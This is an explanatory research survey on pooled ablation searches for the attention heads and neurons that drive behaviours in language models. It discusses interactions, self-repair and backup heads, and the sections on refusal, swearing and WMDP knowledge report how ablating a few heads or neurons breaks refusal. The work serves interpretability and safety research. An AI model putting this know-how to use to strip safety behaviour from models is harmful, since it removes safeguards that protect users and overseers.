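The other heads are not always negligible either. In the run that Bair and colleagues used for their comparison, accuracy fell by 28.1 points with the first head ablated, then by a total of 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points as they added the others in order of rank. The fifth head added 8.8 points, more than the second, third or fourth, although they stopped at five partly because the damage levels off. The damage did level off for rhyming, where ablating the fifth head made the model slightly better.

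### A match with known arithmetic heads

A very different experiment had already identified some of the heads on the mathematics list. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". While the model processed one problem, they replaced the output of a single head or layer with its output on another, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if this made the answer to the first problem less likely or the answer to the second more likely.

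Three heads were important for all four operations. L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator. Each copies that information to the last position in the text, where neurons compute the answer. Bair and colleagues found L16H21 and L15H13 with pooled zero ablation on word problems, although they weren't looking for heads that handle numbers. This is good evidence that the search can find components with a real function.

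The two experiments used different releases of the model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, although Bair and colleagues describe them as the same one. If the two had been trained separately, there would be no reason to expect the same numbered heads to do the same job in both, so Llama 3.1 probably inherited these heads from Llama 3.

Bair and colleagues do not mention a third match, L13H18, which is one of the 20 heads that Nikankin and colleagues needed to account for multiplication. It is fifth on the list from the pooled run, where it added 8.8 points of damage. A head picked at random would have about a 2% chance of being among those 20, so L13H18 is probably an arithmetic head and not a filler. L2H2, however, is on none of the mathematics lists, including those from the exhaustive searches.

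In the earlier study, Nikankin and colleagues found that the neuron layers affected the answers more than the attention heads did. The "mathematics heads" carry the numbers to a large collection of neurons, which do the calculation, each following its own simple rule. One neuron, for example, raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180. Ablating the heads stops the calculation but leaves these neurons in place. This fits with preliminary experiments in which Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others. The model performed poorly, so the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient.

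### When a partial list is not enough

How much low recall matters depends on what the list is for. A researcher who wants a starting point for studying a behaviour needs only one or two real components, and 100 masks are often enough to find them. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability, or to protect every head that sustains refusal, needs to find all of them. The search returns five heads however many matter, so a researcher can't tell from the list whether it is complete.

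Running the search several times and combining the lists should help. If each of the top five heads had the same one-in-three chance of appearing in any 100-mask run, three runs would find about 70% of them, compared with 53% for a single run with 300 masks. The true figure is probably lower, because repeated searches tend to find the same strong heads and miss the same weak ones. The combined list could have up to 15 heads, but testing each one alone takes at most 15 more evaluations.

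A list of the most negative coefficients also leaves out heads that hinder a task. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the pooled search, looked for small groups of heads whose removal raises a model's score. They ablated each head separately and took the ten best candidates. They then tested all 165 pairs and triples of those ten and scored the best group on new questions. Ablating it raised the Arithmetic score of SmolLM3, another small model, from 70.4% to 83.5%. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablation raised the Arithmetic score from 68.0% to 74.3% and the MBPP score from 47.8% to 53.0%.

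A pooled search could estimate these effects from the same masks, as positive coefficients. But most of the gains were only a few points, which a search with 100 questions per mask would probably miss. Nguyen and colleagues used up to 2,000 questions in their search.

They did not use pools to choose their heads, and neither did *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which runs random masks only as a diagnostic. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that testing heads individually can also miss those that matter only in combination. Recall is measured against a one-at-a-time ranking, which has the same weakness, so even perfect recall would not guarantee a complete list of the heads that matter.

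### Ranking heads for communication between models

In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the pooled search to study how much of a model's KV cache a second copy of the model needs when it receives the cache instead of a written message. The KV cache holds vectors called keys and values, which a transformer's heads store for every token of a text and use at later tokens to find and copy information.

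The researchers used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a sender and a receiver. The model has 1,152 attention heads, and every four heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache has 288 groups. The researchers applied 200 masks, each ablating about 5% of the sender's heads, and recorded the receiver's accuracy on 100 questions. They then fitted a Lasso to predict accuracy from which heads were ablated. They added up the coefficients of the four heads in each group, kept the groups with the most negative totals, and set the rest of the cache to zero.

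When the receiver could also read the question, it scored 87.6% on GSM8K with the 50 highest-ranked groups and 60.5% with 50 random ones, so the ranking clearly contains useful information. With ten groups, the ranked and random choices did about equally well, at 88.3% and 88.4%. The receiver could probably solve most of the problems from the question alone, so this comparison is a poor test of the ranking.

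When the receiver could not see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups kept and recovered only with many more. With 250 groups, the GSM8K score was 83.4%, compared with 88.0% for the whole cache. A sparse regression can thus produce a ranking of heads even when the task depends on most of the cache.

Chen and colleagues call their additive fit "a ranking heuristic" and do not assume that heads act independently. They point out that they estimate 1,152 coefficients from 200 measurements, and that many of the lower-ranked coefficients are at or near zero, so tie-breaking can decide which groups they keep. The two stages also use different interventions, since the masks ablate the outputs of heads while the later test deletes parts of the cache. They conclude that a sparse fit alone does not show how many heads a task needs, or that the individual coefficients are reliable.

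## Whether the effects of disabled components add up

A pooled search gives each head a single number for the damage its removal causes, whichever other heads are missing. Bair and colleagues treat any departure from this, such as one head compensating for another's removal, as noise. They defend the approach by pointing out that ablating the heads it finds does damage the model. That result doesn't show whether the search missed other important heads, and one kind of interaction can hide such heads completely.

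### How two heads can combine

Suppose a model scores 80 on some test. The table shows four things that could happen when an experimenter ablates two of its heads.

| Case | Both on | Head 1 off | Head 2 off | Both off | Sum of separate falls | Fall with both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Redundancy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Synergy | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
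| Cancellation | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Two heads are redundant if either can do the task alone, so the score falls only when both are off. They are synergistic if the task requires both, so ablating the second does no further damage. These terms describe what heads contribute when they are on, and Butler and colleagues likewise call a group of training images synergistic if its combined influence is more than the sum of the images' individual influences. The comparison reverses when we measure damage from the intact model, because synergy makes the joint damage smaller than the sum of the individual damages and redundancy makes it larger.

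Cancellation is consistent with additivity. One head helps and the other hinders, so their effects add up to zero. Cancellation makes yes-or-no tests misleading, but a linear fit can separate the two heads if some masks contain only one of them.

Effects can also fail to add up because the score has a limited range. Disabling either of the universal heads L1H29 and L1H31 takes about 77 points off Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score of 78.5, so disabling both can't take off 154. This would look like synergy even if the two heads had unrelated functions.

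### Why small masks miss backups

If each mask ablates a share p of the heads, a head's partner is missing from the model in a share p of the head's own masks. With the numbers in the table, the average effect that the masks show for each head is

synergy: (1 − p) × 40

redundancy: p × 40.

At 2%, that is 39 points for a synergistic head and 0.8 points for a redundant one. Synergistic heads are therefore easy to find with small masks, but redundant ones look harmless.

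The average of 0.8 points is misleading, because most searches would measure exactly zero. Both heads of a pair fall in the same mask with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, so 100 masks have about a 4% chance of testing the pair even once. The other 96% of searches produce no evidence that either head matters. A search that does test the pair would probably still fail, because it would have one mask with a score 40 points too low, and any of the 190 pairs among that mask's 20 heads could explain the drop.

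Better-designed masks of the same size can't solve the problem, because 100 masks of 20 heads can cover at most 19,000 of the 523,776 pairs that 1,024 heads form, or 3.6%. Covering every pair once would take at least 2,757 masks, far more than the 1,024 evaluations of a one-at-a-time search, which tests no pairs.

Larger masks test more pairs. With 100 masks, a given pair has a 22% chance of being tested at least once if each mask disables 5% of the heads, and a 63% chance at 10%. At 50%, about 25 masks would disable both heads, and each head would show an average effect of 20 points. Kim and colleagues could use masks that large because their ablation was gentler, but zeroing half of a language model's heads would normally leave no behaviour to measure.

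### Self-repair in GPT-2 small

Language models contain backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper from DeepMind, reported that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Researchers call this self-repair.

The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on sentences like Li and Janson's, in which Mary gives John an apple. Three heads called name movers copy the right name, "John", to the end of the sentence. Eight backup heads can do a similar job, but contribute much less while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares the damage from ablating these heads separately and together. It measures the damage by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

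| Heads ablated | Sum of separate falls | Fall when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects nearly add up within each group and roughly add up for random sets of heads. But ablating all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter who tested additivity only on the name movers, or only on random heads, would wrongly conclude that it holds throughout the model.

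The separate effects also greatly understate how much the name movers contribute. In the intact model they contribute 2.52 to the gap, nearly all of it, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28. After the removal, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the remaining 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the eight known backups account for only about half of the compensation. To confirm that the backups were causing some of it, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the gap fell by a further 0.57.

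### Ablating each head twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its title, looks for backups to a set of heads that the experimenter already knows about:

1. Ablate each of the other heads alone and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
2. Ablate the known heads together and leave them off.
3. Ablate each of the other heads again and measure the further change.
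4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

The researchers scored rankings by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking the heads by their separate effects scored 0.603, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The paper's tables give 0.665 for the best gradient-based method that examined only the intact model, but its abstract gives 0.815. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the separate effects scored 0.753 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.974.

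A short proof explains why examining the intact model may not be enough. Let q be 1 when the known heads are on and 0 when they are off, and let b be the activation of a possible backup, which ablation sets to 0. Suppose that the strength of the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b.

The answer depends entirely on b once q is 0, but while q is 1, ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant head would give exactly the same results, so no method that measures heads one at a time in the intact model can tell the two apart.

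Conditional co-ablation took 283 evaluations for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every candidate with each of the three name movers separately would have taken 567 and would have missed interactions among three or more heads. A candidate's growth in step 4 reflects all of its interactions with the removed set, however many heads they involve, but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

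The ranking is still far from a complete list of backups. Its top eight heads include four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 include six. The method also depends on starting with the right heads. Starting with one of the three name movers gave a score of 0.94, but starting with random sets that did about as much damage as all three gave only 0.43. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the score to 0.74. The top five heads from a pooled search usually include some irrelevant ones, so an experimenter should test them individually before using them as the known set.

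Researchers have reliable labels for backup heads only in GPT-2 small, and the results for other models are less clear. One test removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with ten more heads chosen by various methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total damage was 2.9 times that of a random choice when conditional co-ablation chose the ten heads, and 3.8 times when they were the heads with the largest separate effects. Conditional co-ablation did better than ranking heads by separate effect in five of the eight models, though in one of those five the margin was negligible.

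Another way to find backups is to look for heads that are active at the same times as the name movers. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93 in GPT-2 small, without any ablation. The proof covers measurements of single heads, so it doesn't rule out this method, which compares heads with each other. However, all the known backups are in the last three layers, and among the heads in those layers the score fell to 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

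Xu (2026) grouped heads by shared activity and ablated each group together. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, this caused more damage than ablating matched random sets. A pooled search could likewise put heads that are active together in the same mask, which would make it more likely to ablate a head and its backup at the same time.

### Searching for interactions directly

Conditional co-ablation can't start if neither head of a pair has any effect alone. Finding such a pair requires searching for combinations, which two related algorithms do using the Fourier transform. Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced the earlier one, Spectral Explainer, in *SPEX* (2025). Its successor, ProxySPEX, needs less computation.

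Let f(S) be the score when the heads in S are off. Every set T of heads has a Fourier coefficient:

F(T) = average of (−1)^|S∩T| f(S) over all possible masks S,

where |S∩T| is the number of heads in T that the mask ablates. For two heads, this gives

F(1) = [f(none) − f(1) + f(2) − f(both)] / 4

F(1, 2) = [f(none) − f(1) − f(2) + f(both)] / 4.

In the first table, the pair coefficient F(1, 2) is zero for the additive and cancelling heads, −10 for the redundant heads and +10 for the synergistic ones. The single coefficients are 10 in both the redundant and the synergistic case, so with half the heads off on average, a linear fit would show that both heads matter but not whether they replace or depend on each other. The sign of the pair coefficient distinguishes these two cases.

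A set of 96 heads has 2⁹⁶ coefficients, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so computing them all is impossible. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves only a few heads. It fixes its masks in advance so that each measurement combines many coefficients, then separates them with decoding methods from the theory of error-correcting codes. This is sparse recovery applied to combinations of heads instead of single heads. It needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five parts among 100.

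ProxySPEX also assumes hierarchy, meaning that if a combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it probably matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this by taking the combinations with the largest coefficients and removing one member from each. On two tasks, more than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to represent the model's behaviour on each input.

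To use this structure, ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might branch first on whether head 1 is on and then, if it is off, on whether head 2 is on, so a path through the tree describes a combination of heads. The algorithm then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs, and was three to five times as fast overall.

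These tests masked words, sentences and patches of images, not heads. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what single effects can miss. GPT-4o mini answered an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method attributed the errors to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX identified a combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". With all four replaced, the model almost never failed. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as highly transferable because it treats the model as a black box, but notes that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

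The trees perform poorly when interactions are not hierarchical. In one simulation, Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random sets of five inputs, with no effects from any smaller sets, and the trees had trouble learning it. A simple backup pair avoids this problem because each component also has a nonzero coefficient of its own. Larger groups of backups are harder to find because their coefficients are smaller. If any one of five heads can do a job worth 40 points, every coefficient is only 40/2⁵, or 1.25, in size.

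### Interactions in Llama 3.1 8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They studied three blocks of three layers, each block containing 96 heads. For each block, they scored the model on 120 of the questions under 5,000 masks, each of which zeroed about half of the block's heads.

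They then divided the fitted model's spectral energy, the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, into three parts. Because the coefficients are independent when all masks are equally likely, each part is also a share of the predicted variation in the score.

| Layers | Separate effects | Interactions within a layer | Interactions between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
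| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

An additive fit could thus account for four-fifths of the predicted variation in the first block but only half in the last. The growth in the unaccounted share comes entirely from interactions within a layer. The ablation method may cause some of these interactions. After zeroing some of a layer's heads, the researchers scaled up the output of the rest to compensate, doubling it if half were missing. Each remaining head's influence therefore depended on how many others in its layer were off, which is itself an interaction. The same rescaling applied in all three blocks, so it doesn't obviously explain the growth with depth.

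The study couldn't detect interactions between distant layers because it never ablated heads from two blocks together. The 10 to 12% figure applies to neighbouring layers and is little evidence about self-repair by much later layers.

To test whether the interactions were useful, Butler and colleagues chose which heads to keep using ProxySPEX, the Lasso, or the best of 5,000 random sets. ProxySPEX gave the most accurate pruned models in every block, with gains of 1 to 11 points. But six of the nine gains were 4 points or less, and the test used only the remaining 111 questions, so an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The largest gain was in layers 1–3, where interactions had the smallest share, so the benefit of modelling interactions did not simply increase with their measured strength.

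The percentages would be very different in a search with small masks. If a pair's separate effects stay the same, the ratio of the variation due to its interaction to the variation due to those effects is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of heads disabled. This factor is 0.25 when half the heads are off and about 0.02 when 2% are off, so interactions would matter about 13 times less relative to separate effects. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry's additive fit predicted GPT-2's outputs well with similarly small masks. That success doesn't rule out backups, because masks this small almost never disable both members of a pair, so the pair's interaction adds almost nothing to the variation.

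### Evidence for ignoring interactions

Bair and colleagues argue that their search doesn't need to model interactions. To test this, they used both their own method and ProxySPEX to find five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Fall on GSM8K | Fall on Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| Additive fit | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 | 61.2 |
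| Additive fit | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 | 46.1 |

The additive fit matched ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations while searching the whole model. Its result here may even have been worse than usual by chance, since the average fall with 300 masks in the main results was 52.4 points.

However, ProxySPEX was given only a tenth as many runs as Butler and colleagues had used for a block of 96 heads. Their rule for input masks would require at least 1,264 runs for 96 parts. The search also covered only layers 14 to 16. In Bair and colleagues' numbering, these layers contain the two strongest mathematics heads, L15H13 and L16H21, so the restriction made those heads easier to find. It also excluded others, including L13H18, whose ablation also damages mathematics.

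A more basic limitation is that the comparison rewards finding strong heads, which small masks do well with or without interactions. It doesn't test whether either method can find backups. The result supports the narrower claim that modelling interactions is probably not worthwhile for locating a few strong heads on a small budget.

Bair and colleagues' cumulative ablations are a more direct check on additivity. The table gives the total fall at each step for both swearing and GSM8K.

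| Heads ablated | GSM8K | Swearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 81.8 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 90.1 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 85.4 |

These totals alone can't show whether the effects add up, because only the first row gives the effect of a single head. For mathematics, the lists of heads from the other searches provide some of the missing information. If all the lists are in order of rank, ablating L15H13 alone caused a fall of 28.1 points, and ablating L16H21 as the fourth head increased the fall by 5.8 points. Yet the one-at-a-time search ranked L16H21 above L15H13, which suggests that ablating L16H21 alone would also cause a fall of roughly 28 points. The two effects would then add up to about 56 points, but Bair and colleagues report a fall of only 35 when they ablated both heads.

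This looks like synergy. The work of Nikankin and colleagues suggests that it occurs because each head carries one of the two numbers in a calculation, and a model that has lost one number gains little from still having the other. So the additive assumption fails for the two strongest heads in the search's best-known success. The search still worked because its masks rarely contained both heads, so each head usually showed its full effect.

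The swearing figures are harder to interpret. Adding the second and fifth heads to the ablated set raised the score by 7 and 10 points, which shouldn't happen if each of the five heads promotes swearing and their effects add up. But with only 12 prompts, an average reply accounts for about 8% of the swear words, so one or two unusual replies could explain these rises. Ablating the first head, L11H2, also left only 18 points for the others to remove.

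The one-at-a-time search for swearing produced a larger discrepancy. The five heads it found included L11H2, yet ablating all five lowered swearing by only 59.9 points, 22 points less than ablating L11H2 alone. The other four heads had seemed to promote swearing when tested separately. Either some of them have the opposite effect once L11H2 is ablated, or their high ranks were mostly noise, which is at least as likely given how few prompts were used.

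### When an additive fit is enough

An additive fit with small masks works for finding a few strong heads to study, provided that each has an effect when ablated alone. It also works when a behaviour depends on a chain of heads that are all necessary, because ablating any one of them breaks the chain and small masks rarely remove two at once. Refusal may partly depend on such a chain.

The coefficients are less reliable for predicting the effect of disabling several heads together. Testing all 32 on/off combinations of five heads would measure every interaction among them, and the cumulative ablations already cover six of those combinations. For most uses, one evaluation with all five heads off is enough, since it measures their joint effect directly.

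An experimenter could look for backups to those five heads by running a second pooled search with the five ablated in every mask. Any backup would then show its full effect each time a mask ablated it. The second search would take another 100 or 200 evaluations, compared with about 2,000 for conditional co-ablation in a model with 1,024 heads. It would work only if ablating the five heads left enough of the behaviour to measure.

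The additive fit is least reliable when it identifies no important components. Bair and colleagues found no heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal greatly reduced its score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The knowledge may be spread over many components, or a few heads may compensate for one another when some are removed, and their masks could not distinguish the two. A pooled search may likewise find no refusal heads if several parallel routes can each produce a refusal. Training that deliberately spreads safety across components would make this more likely.

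Masks confined to one block of the model would test for such backups better. In a block of 96 heads, each mask would ablate 48, or about 5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 100 such masks would ablate each pair in the block together about 25 times. Repeating this for all eleven blocks would take 1,100 evaluations and still cover only 9% of the pairs in the model, so the experimenter would need some reason to expect the backups to be in the same few layers.

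## How few components safety-relevant behaviours depend on

A pooled search saves evaluations only if few components matter. Estimates of how many components a safety-relevant behaviour depends on range from a single attention head to about 20,000 neurons. Some of this variation reflects real differences between behaviours, but much of it comes from how researchers scored the behaviour and intervened on the model.

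### Swearing

Bair and colleagues searched for swearing heads in all six of their models. The table shows how far the number of swear words fell when they ablated the top five heads, relative to a count of 100 for the intact model. The last column gives the average number of points lost on four general benchmarks.

| Model | Fall in swearing | Fall on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 0.5 |
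| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 0.1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the effect comes from one head, L11H2. Ablating it alone removed 82% of the swear words. The greedy search, the one-at-a-time search and both kinds of pooled search all put this head first. The other 16 places on their four lists went to 16 different heads, so chance probably decided most of them.

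The results for the other models are harder to interpret. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average fall. This spread could arise because the behaviour depends on one head that the search found in only some runs, or because a score based on 12 prompts is noisy. An exhaustive search would help to distinguish these explanations, but Bair and colleagues report exhaustive searches only for Llama 3.1 8B.

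The prompts also limit what the result means. All 12 ask for swear words, often for a harmless reason, such as a parent wanting to know which words to forbid or a site owner needing a list for a filter. A model that declined to answer, or replaced letters with asterisks, would score as low as one that could no longer swear. L11H2 might therefore affect the model's willingness to answer such questions. None of the prompts tests whether a model swears without being asked, which a developer would be more likely to worry about.

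### Hazardous knowledge

The same method found no small group of heads that hazardous knowledge depends on in Llama 3.1 8B. When Bair and colleagues ablated the top five heads for each part of WMDP, the score fell from 72.5 to 72.0 on biology, from 53.2 to 50.0 on chemistry and from 45.9 to 43.3 on cybersecurity. The largest fall at any step was 3.7 points, which came from ablating four chemistry heads. Their other searches, including the greedy one, did not produce large falls either.

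One head in the last layer appears on three of the four biology lists and three of the four cybersecurity lists. But it is also on both exhaustive lists for Arithmetic, another multiple-choice test, so it may help the model choose an answer whatever the subject.

In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head lowered every WMDP score to about 25%, which is chance. The table shows the scores before and after ablation, along with scores on three other tests, including ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

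| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, intact | One head ablated | Llama 3.2 1B, intact | One head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 26.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 | 45.9 | 24.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 34.0 |

MMLU falls as far as WMDP, so these heads are not a store of dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues call them "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, but the ARC result suggests their role may be even narrower, only helping the model match answers to letters. The standard testing software scores MMLU and WMDP by which letter the model picks, but scores ARC by the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer.

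A developer who ablated such a head would see WMDP accuracy fall to chance and might conclude that the model had lost the knowledge. Asking the same questions without answer choices would reveal the mistake. In the 3B model, a second head in the same layer has almost the same effect when ablated alone, so the task seems to need both. A search with small masks finds such pairs easily, so it is likely to produce this false lead.

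### Attention heads and refusal

Much of the evidence that refusal depends on few attention heads goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhou, Yu and colleagues, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, one at a time and measured the share of harmful requests the model then answered. Ablating a head usually made almost no difference, but a small minority of heads had a large effect.

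They also developed the score that *SafeSeek* describes, which needs less compute and does not require full replies. Their original formula counts any change in the model's next-word predictions on a harmful request, not only a fall in the probability of refusal. When they ablated the highest-scoring head for each request, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 4% to 64%. To find heads that matter across many requests, they ran a greedy search based on changes in the model's internal activations. Ablating three of those heads raised the share by 72 percentage points on one set of requests and 68 on another. Ablating more than three had a smaller effect, partly because the model began to write nonsense, which did not count as a harmful answer.

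These numbers depend heavily on the type of ablation. In the main experiments, the ablated head still produced an output, but it averaged over the text instead of picking out particular words. Zhou and colleagues also tried scaling the head's output to almost nothing, which is close to the zero ablation that Bair and colleagues use. Ablating heads this way, when they were chosen for a whole set of requests, raised the share of requests answered by at most 3 percentage points. The ten highest-ranked heads were almost entirely different under the two types of ablation.

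Self-repair could explain the difference, if other heads compensate when one is zeroed but not when its output is misleading. A head that averages over a harmful request could also cause later layers to process the request as harmless, a kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. In either case, a pooled search that zeroes heads might find no refusal heads in this model, even though one-at-a-time tests with the averaging method found several. Or it might find some that Zhou and colleagues missed, because their test of all 1,024 heads on full replies used only the averaging method.

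The important heads seem to acquire their role mostly during the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues restored the finished model's attention weights to their values from before safety training, it refused harmful requests almost as reliably. Vicuna, a different chat model built from the same base, shares many of the important heads, so a list from one model could shorten the search in a related one.

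*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in models trained to reason step by step, a small fraction of heads push the model away from refusing. Ablating these heads would be useful to a defender, but in a yes-or-no search their effect could cancel out that of refusal heads in the same mask.

### Neurons that carry safety training

Estimates for neurons are much higher. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each, first to follow instructions and then to avoid harmful replies. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions of each model. To test the ranking, they had the less safe version write replies, and at every token they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those from the safer version.

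Replacing about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of those in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance. Replacing random sets of the same size, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The later conference version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also reports about 5%.

The 90% figure seems to come from comparing the two versions' final scores, which overstates the recovery because the less safe version already scored well in some cases. As a share of the improvement from safety training, the recovery on the main test was complete in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it was between 71% and 82%.

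The experiment shows that 20,000 neurons are enough to transfer most of the safety training. It doesn't show that the model needs all of them, and ablating a much smaller set might be enough to break refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ablating 0.2% to 3% of neurons removed nearly all safe behaviour.

The training method may also have inflated the count. Chen and colleagues used a technique that can only rescale neuron activations, so the models could learn safety only through changes to neurons. Ordinary training can change attention too. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B before and after its developers trained it as an assistant, and found that all the changes above their detection threshold were in the attention layers. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms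 of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* also places most safety neurons in the attention layers, though it defines "neuron" more broadly, and reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters.

### What 5% would mean for a pooled search

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each have 458,752 neurons. When the number that matter is a fixed share q of all N neurons, the counting bound on yes-or-no tests is very close to

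N × h(q),

where h is the entropy function from the formula for noisy tests. For 5% of neurons, h(0.05) is about 0.286, and 458,752 × 0.286 is about 131,000.

The table compares this with smaller numbers of relevant neurons. The last column applies Wainwright's threshold for the Lasso, which assumes an idealized design.

| Neurons that matter | Share of all neurons | Minimum yes-or-no tests | Measurements for the Lasso |
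|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | 88 | 136 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 727 | 1,355 |
| 918 | 0.2% | about 9,500 | about 25,000 |
| 22,938 | 5% | about 131,000 | about 619,000 |

If a behaviour depends on 5% of the neurons, even a perfect adaptive scheme would need about 131,000 evaluations, only 71% fewer than the 458,752 in a one-at-a-time search. The Lasso would need more measurements than there are neurons. At ten minutes per evaluation, 131,000 evaluations take two and a half years, while 88 take 15 hours.

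A real search would probably need well over 88 evaluations, even if only five neurons mattered. A random pool must contain about 59,000 neurons, or 13% of the total, to have an even chance of including at least one of the five. Ablating that many at once might well destroy the model's output. Pools containing 1% of the neurons would require 100 evaluations just to include every neuron once.

Another problem at 5% is that if a behaviour depends on 20,000 neurons, ablating one of them probably changes the score too little to measure. Group testing would then have no positive components to find. An experimenter would have to search for larger units, such as heads or layers, or rank the neurons without using ablation.

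### Fifty neurons and the wording of refusals

Liu and colleagues found a much smaller number for a narrower behaviour. Among the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, they identified 50 that largely control how the model phrases a refusal. To find them, they combined each neuron's influence on the first word of the reply with its response to small changes in the prompt, without using pools.

Ablating the 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of the replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. In 57% of cases the model replaced a stock refusal, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical. The model still gave these warnings when Liu and colleagues ablated 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warnings come from knowledge that the model acquired in its original training and that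 does not depend on a few neurons.

How sparse refusal appears therefore depends on the score. A search that checked only for stock phrases could find a few dozen neurons and appear to succeed, even though the same neurons would have almost no effect on harmful compliance. Scores based on stock phrases take little compute, but a pooled search should use one only if the wording itself is the behaviour of interest.

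One result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the others. On a smaller set of 16 prompts, ablating the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. Those replies were only 60 tokens long, so some may have counted as compliance because they did not open with a refusal. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The test on 520 requests is the stronger evidence.

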